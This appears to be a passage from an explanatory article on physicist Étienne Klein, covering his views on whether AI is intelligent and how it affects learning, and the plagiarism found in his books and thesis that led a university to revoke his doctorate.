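Klein does not claim to be an expert on AI. *Will AI enhance or distort our ‘vie de l’esprit’?*, which the French telecoms company Orange published with a video interview in January 2024, describes him as a "self-confessed non-expert".

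He objects first to the word "intelligence". On 4 April 2025 he told Radio Classique that AI only mimics intelligence. According to a machine-made summary of the interview, Video Highlight's *Intelligence artificielle : «L'IA n'est pas intelligente, elle mime l'intelligence»*, he said that talking to ChatGPT can create the illusion of an intelligent partner. He did not dismiss the technology, and mentioned that the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics had gone to work on artificial neural networks.

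Whether AI is intelligent depends on the definition of intelligence. When John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed a research project on "artificial intelligence" in 1955, they meant getting a machine to behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human being. By that standard, a machine that imitates intelligence well enough is intelligent. Klein needs a stricter definition, presumably one that requires understanding, and he may have become less firm about it. On 22 May 2026 the magazine Marianne headlined an interview with his remark that any definition of intelligence must be flexible.

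France Culture's blurb for the episode with Souverain was more categorical, saying that AI understands neither true nor false and only spots correlations. These may not be Klein's own words, but the idea is close to his remarks about mimicry. There is evidence against the claim that AI only spots correlations. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on nothing but lists of moves from the board game Othello, and it developed an internal record of which pieces were where. When the researchers altered this record, the model's choice of moves changed to match. People can still disagree about whether to call that understanding, but describing it as spotting correlations leaves a lot out.

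In the Radio Classique interview, Klein also compared AI with Galileo, who claimed that all bodies fall at the same rate in a vacuum. Galileo had never observed a vacuum, and in air a stone falls faster than a feather. Modern physics therefore began with very little data and a law that contradicted appearances. A machine trained on records of ordinary falling objects might have concluded that heavy things fall faster. Klein seems to have left open whether AI could overtake physics by analysing enough data.

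The history is more favourable to the machine than this suggests. In 1638 Galileo described how the differences in speed between falling bodies shrink as the medium gets thinner, from water to air, and inferred that they would vanish in a vacuum. He was extrapolating from observations, which software can also do. In 2020 Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published a program that used tables of numbers to recover 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, although the equations were already known and the data were artificial.

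AI has also changed since Klein spoke in April 2025. That July, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and by late 2026 AI systems had proved some of the best-known open conjectures in mathematics. Proofs do not come from sifting through measurements, so the contrast between Galileo's reasoning and a machine's data no longer distinguishes human from machine very well. Asking AI to develop a new physical theory would test his question more closely.

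Klein has also lectured on how AI affects its users. The video site AgoraVox reposted one talk, *À l'ère de l'IA, comment penser ?* ("How to think in the age of AI?"), on 20 June 2026, and posted another on 15 September with an outline by the uploader. Neither post gives the date of the lecture. According to the outline, the second talk's main idea is that learning means making one's own mind work as well as receiving an answer, and that ChatGPT's instant replies are a trap for students. The talk also includes the chorizo hoax as an exercise in telling true from false.

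An experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students partly supports what he said about learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues let some of them practise mathematics with GPT-4. These students solved 48 per cent more practice problems than classmates without it, but then did 17 per cent worse in an unaided exam. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely removed this harm, so the harm depended on how students got help.

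Klein's views on AI and truth follow from what he had said about politics. In his interview with The Connexion he distinguished lying from "bullshit", as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt did. A liar knows the truth and hides it, while a bullshitter doesn't care what is true, and Klein put Trump in the second group. On Radio Classique he again contrasted lying with spreading falsehoods without discernment. He also cited a report by the Académie des technologies, of which he is a member, on the risk that generative AI will favour false information over true. He thinks people may also be drawn to false information, which would make the problem worse. ChatGPT also appears in the title of his June 2026 statement responding to the accusations of plagiarism.

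Klein does not appear to have taken a public position on whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The lecture posted in September has "danger" in its title, but its outline is mostly about schooling, attention, disinformation and whether chatbots will replace human company. The outline also includes an old warning about robots, probably from Georges Bernanos, whose *La France contre les robots* (1947) attacked a society organised around machines and efficiency. The organisers of his 19 January 2026 lecture asked, in OpenAgenda's *Les Grands Amphis "Transports physiques"*, whether the union of mind and body might one day migrate elsewhere through AI.

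According to Orange, Klein wants AI to be supervised and regulated, and wants a public debate about which decisions people should delegate to it, but Orange doesn't name any particular rule. In the one sentence it quotes directly, he says only that a democratic society should be able to discuss what relationship it wants with new technologies.

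## What plagiarism was found in his work, and how did institutions respond?

### The 2016 reports and the loss of IHEST

The first public evidence came on 30 November 2016, when the weekly magazine *L'Express* reported that many passages in Klein's new biography of Einstein were almost identical to other people's writing, with no quotation marks and no source. According to *Science*, he had copied the novelist Stefan Zweig, among others. 陈 quotes the magazine's observation that the most personal and literary passages, the ones that made the book a pleasure to read, were often not Klein's own. These passages are stronger evidence of copying than similar explanations of physics would be, because two writers are unlikely to arrive separately at the same personal reflection in the same words.

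*L'Express* also said that Klein's column about the perfect free kick in football borrowed heavily from a 1986 book by the physicists Gilles Cohen-Tannoudji and Michel Spiro, according to Plagiarism Today's *The Long Overdue Downfall of Étienne Klein*. Cohen-Tannoudji defended Klein, saying that Klein did not need to cite him in a column and had given him credit on the radio and elsewhere. Spiro and Klein had edited the conference volume on the arrow of time together.

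Klein defended the short passages by saying that physicists discussing settled science don't have to name a source for every statement. Nobody who writes that the Earth goes round the Sun, he argued, uses quotation marks or cites Copernicus, Galileo and Foucault. He called the long passages mistakes that he regretted, and blamed muddled notes. He also said he had read so much that he had come to take other people's words for his own.

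*L'Express* was complaining about copied wording, which Klein's comparison with Copernicus doesn't justify. Anyone may state a fact without a reference, but a writer can explain that the Earth goes round the Sun without using another author's sentence.

After these replies, *L'Express* found seven more cases. One was in Klein's 2013 book on Ettore Majorana, an Italian theoretical physicist who disappeared in 1938. The book opens with a reflection on writing, which Klein likens to an illness and even to madness. The magazine reported that this passage came almost word for word from a 1995 book by the philosopher Clément Rosset. Muddled notes might explain the match, but shared scientific knowledge can't, because the passage isn't about science.

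The research ministry commissioned an independent inquiry, and in 2017 Klein lost the presidency of IHEST, the training institute for senior officials. Plagiarism Today overlooks this when it says the affair had no significant consequences, but little else changed. The CEA and France Culture kept him on, and he published more than ten more books. Olivier Sartenaer, a philosopher of science at the University of Namur in Belgium, later told *Science* that the publishers and broadcasters who kept working with Klein gave a strong impression of nepotism, or at least indulgence. Nobody seems to have checked his thesis at this stage.

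### How two journalists examined the thesis

In 2024, Loris Guémart and Jean Abbiateci examined Klein's 1999 thesis, published as *L'Unité de la physique*, for Arrêt sur images. They had already published an article showing that Klein reused whole passages from his own columns and books, as well as other people's, without telling readers.

The journalists worked without plagiarism software. When a sentence didn't sound like Klein, they searched for it in Google Books. For books still in copyright, Google Books often shows only a few lines around a match, too little to establish how much a writer has taken. The journalists therefore found the printed books at the Bibliothèque nationale de France and the university's own library and compared them with the thesis.

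陈 reports that the journalists found unattributed copying from at least 22 authors on 88 of its 429 pages, or about 20 per cent. A page counts even if Klein wrote the rest of it, so Schepman is wrong to describe this as 20 per cent of the text. But the true number of pages is probably higher, because the journalists could find a passage only if its style made them suspicious and Google had scanned the original.

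The copying starts on the first page, where two sentences on the mind's longing for unity come from Albert Camus's *Le Mythe de Sisyphe* (1942) and four more come from the philosophers Jean-Michel Besnier and Daniel Parrochia. On the first page of the introduction, Klein used a 1947 article by the physicist Louis de Broglie.

*Les copiés-collés d'Étienne Klein dans sa thèse* (Arrêt sur images, 2024) sets passages from Klein's thesis beside their sources. These include specialist works, but also a popular illustrated book on Einstein by the physicist Françoise Balibar, a magazine article on number symbolism in the Middle Ages, and encyclopaedia entries on Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas. About sixteen of the comparisons, the most for any source, are with a 1997 paper by Dominique Lambert on why mathematics works so well in science. Klein also copied from Rosset in the thesis, though from a different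 book, at least fourteen years before he did so in the opening of the Majorana biography.

Several of the originals were only a year or two old when Klein defended the thesis, which makes it harder to believe that he had read them long before and forgotten whose words they were.

According to the journalists' analysis, Klein would quote some writers correctly and then, some pages later, reproduce much more of their text without quotation marks or a note. The correct quotations could make the copying harder to notice, because readers assume that text outside quotation marks is the author's own.

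The clearest example is an article on Einstein by Gerald Holton, an American physicist and historian of science. Klein copied five pages of the French translation and gave a source for only one fragment. Because the thesis named Holton, readers who recognised his ideas could assume that the reference covered everything, while others would assume that Klein had written whatever stood outside the quotation marks. This doesn't prove that he meant to mislead anyone, since someone who copies extracts into a notebook can lose track of which words are his, although that is less likely with five pages.

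### The jury and the other copied authors

Three of the copied authors sat on the thesis jury. Two of them were Michel Paty, a philosopher of physics, and Lambros Couloubaritsis, a historian of ancient philosophy. The journalists' file has a dozen comparisons with Couloubaritsis's books alone.

Plagiarism Today places Klein's thesis in what it calls the "Dark Age of Academic Plagiarism", from the mid-1990s to the late 2000s, when universities had the internet but few or no tools for detecting copying. The detection service Turnitin began checking texts for similarity only in 2000. The lack of tools helps to explain why nobody noticed the sentences from Camus or de Broglie, but the thesis also contained sentences by members of its jury. In a French doctorate, jury members read the thesis before questioning the candidate in public, so they could have recognised their own writing without software.

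Couloubaritsis, at least, did not object when the journalists contacted him. He said people who teach or hold seminars together are not always aware of what they borrow from one another, and described the borrowing as a relationship of academic transmission. A French philosopher of science, who asked to remain anonymous, cited Montaigne in Klein's defence, said intellectual property pollutes thought, and condemned the pursuit of Klein.

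Klein copied an entire page from a translated article by Jan Willem van Holten, a physicist at Leiden University in the Netherlands, on the unification of the fundamental forces. Van Holten said that he had never met Klein or been in touch with him, had certainly not given permission, and considered it plagiarism.

Even permission would not have settled the matter. An author can forgive the use of his sentences, as Cohen-Tannoudji did. But a university awards a doctorate for the candidate's own work, so it needs to know which parts are his even if the other authors do not object.

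Stéphanie Ruphy, the philosopher of science who told Times Higher Education that Klein's peers do not recognise him as one of them, also blamed the jury and the media that amplified his authority. She said that a field's credibility depends on the rigour of its thesis juries, and that professional or personal relationships must not lower their standards. In her view, it is better to have no academic credentials than to promote credentials that don't match one's standing among researchers.

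### The search of his other writings

Abbiateci then built a program, the *Recopilleur*, to automate the searches that he and Guémart had done by hand, and applied it to Klein's other work. By April 2026 he had identified 69 cases himself, according to Schepman. He had also listed more than a hundred copied authors, including those found by other investigators. The phrase "100 plagiarisms" in the headline of Schepman's article does not distinguish between the two counts. The texts date from 1991, the year of Klein's first book, to 2025.

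In a 2017 lecture at the Bibliothèque nationale de France, Klein repeated paragraphs word for word from a book by the astrophysicist Marc Lachièze-Rey, another of his co-authors. They included a remark that sounds improvised, in which he told the audience he was trying to speak in fairly neutral terms.

### The university's inquiry and the sanctions

In August 2024 the journalists published their findings on the thesis, and about a month later Université Paris Cité opened an inquiry. Research-integrity officers from the university and the CEA led it, with help from specialists in detecting plagiarism, and finished in November 2025. In early June 2026 the university's disciplinary committee heard Klein, who came with a lawyer. The university then revoked his doctorate and banned him from enrolling for another at any university in France. The investigation took about 14 months, so the 20 months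 given in most accounts must include the disciplinary stage.

Most of these details come from Arrêt sur images, since the university has confirmed only its "individual decisions". Its president, Édouard Kaminski, told *Science* that the law did not allow him to comment on an individual case, but that the university had issued no statement contradicting the press. 李 and 王 note that observers took this as indirect confirmation, and that Klein did not deny losing his doctorate when *Le Monde* interviewed him.

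The best-known finding, that about two-thirds of the pages contain plagiarism, also comes from the press. CNEWS's *Le physicien Étienne Klein déchu de son titre de docteur* (2026) attributes it to Arrêt sur images, while 陈 attributes it to an anonymous source who spoke to *Le Monde*. The figure is more credible because two newsrooms reported much the same thing, but outsiders can't check it because the university has not published its report. If the inquiry counted pages as the journalists did, two-thirds would be about 286 pages, more than three times as many as they found. Better tools or a lower threshold for what counts as copying could explain the difference.

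French public bodies normally have four months to withdraw a decision in someone's favour, even an unlawful one, but the limit does not apply if the person obtained the decision by fraud. The university has not published its reasons for revoking the 27-year-old degree, so it is unclear whether it relied on this exception. Klein could challenge the revocation in an administrative court. 陈 mentions no appeal in an account from 17 August 2026.

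On 19 June, a week after the news broke, France Culture's management told Radio France's mediator, who deals with listeners' complaints, that *La Conversation scientifique* would not return in the autumn. Satellifacts reported that the university's decision was the reason. The station had kept the programme after the *L'Express* articles and for almost two years after the journalists examined the thesis.

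By 2 July the CEA had also withdrawn Klein's title of research director. It has commented only on the title, so it is unclear whether he still runs LARSIM.

Arnaud Saint-Martin, the member of parliament who asked OPECST to remove Klein from its scientific council, told Times Higher Education that academic authorities and people at the highest levels of politics had been lenient with him. Michel Dubois, director of the French Office for Research Integrity, told the same publication that French universities very rarely revoke doctorates. He wanted them to explain how they handle allegations and what they conclude, as far as confidentiality allows. Raphaël Lévy, a physicist who has reported misconduct at his own university, criticised French institutions for keeping silent until the very end, but found it reassuring that the university had acted against someone of such high status.

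### Klein's defence and the replies

Klein did not answer Guémart when the journalists showed him their findings before publication. Later in August 2024 he posted a long reply saying that he had been less rigorous 25 years earlier than he was now, but deleted it within hours. On 22 August he apologised, explaining that his subject had been very broad, mixing fundamental physics, philosophy and history. He said he had sometimes made the mistake, "no doubt to give myself confidence", of relying on other people's writing and making it his own. He said he knew he had broken certain rules and asked people to excuse him.

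He was more combative a year later, in a post from August 2025. He cited an article in which a journalist argued that academic custom in the 1990s had allowed, or even encouraged, such borrowing in a thesis, and added that every member of his jury had defended him. He deleted this post within hours as well.

Klein's fullest defence is a four-page statement of 12 June 2026, the day after the revocation became public. Its title refers to quotation marks, rewriting and ChatGPT. He wrote that he had read widely throughout his 36 years as an author, and that he sometimes absorbed things he found true and well put and used them later, not always consciously. He argued that such sentences were "shared knowledge before being the property of their authors". He accepted full responsibility for the "borrowings" in the thesis, but said he had been quite certain at the time that this was the right way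 to work. He did not use the word "plagiarism" or mention the loss of his doctorate.

In his 2024 apology, Klein said he had broken rules out of a lack of confidence, but in 2026 he said he had been certain that he was following good practice. He may have meant the point about unconscious absorption to apply to his books rather than the thesis, but it can't explain copying that he believed was correct.

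The appeal to 1990s practice also conflicts with something Klein said before anyone had accused him, because the rule he remembered from that decade was much the same as today's. In a 2014 public-radio interview, he said that writing his thesis had taught him rigour. He had to make sure that each sentence followed logically from the last, check whether anyone had already said what he was saying, and cite them if they had.

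His argument about the jury is stronger. The defence lasted more than six hours, and he says every member had read the whole text. They awarded the degree with their congratulations, and none took offence at the "few sentences" in it that some of them had written. If the jurors recognised their own words, he had some reason to think he had done nothing wrong. But the dozen comparisons for Couloubaritsis alone are hard to reconcile with "few sentences". The jurors also could not approve copying they had missed, and they had no authority to excuse the use of van Holten's page.

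Klein said that he changed how he writes after 2016 and that his books are now full of sentences in quotation marks. A book can fit that description and still contain copied passages. Abbiateci's cases continue to 2025, and the latest that Arrêt sur images had reported by mid-August 2026 came from a book that Gallimard published that year.

In the rest of the statement, Klein called his critics "zealots of the quotation mark" and asked why they hunted for missing punctuation in decades-old texts instead of pursuing scientific errors, lies and fake papers written by AI. Sartenaer, the philosopher in Namur, called Klein's arguments fallacious and said they sent a terrible signal to students and researchers. He thought the university's decision was courageous and might increase public trust in science by showing that even a famous person can face sanctions for misconduct.

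Klein also argued that ChatGPT and similar systems now rewrite so much human text that the ideas of authorship, originality and quotation have become less clear. This is a reasonable point about the present, since chatbot users often cannot tell whose work an answer draws on. The thesis is a simpler case, because Klein had the books he was copying from and knew who had written them.
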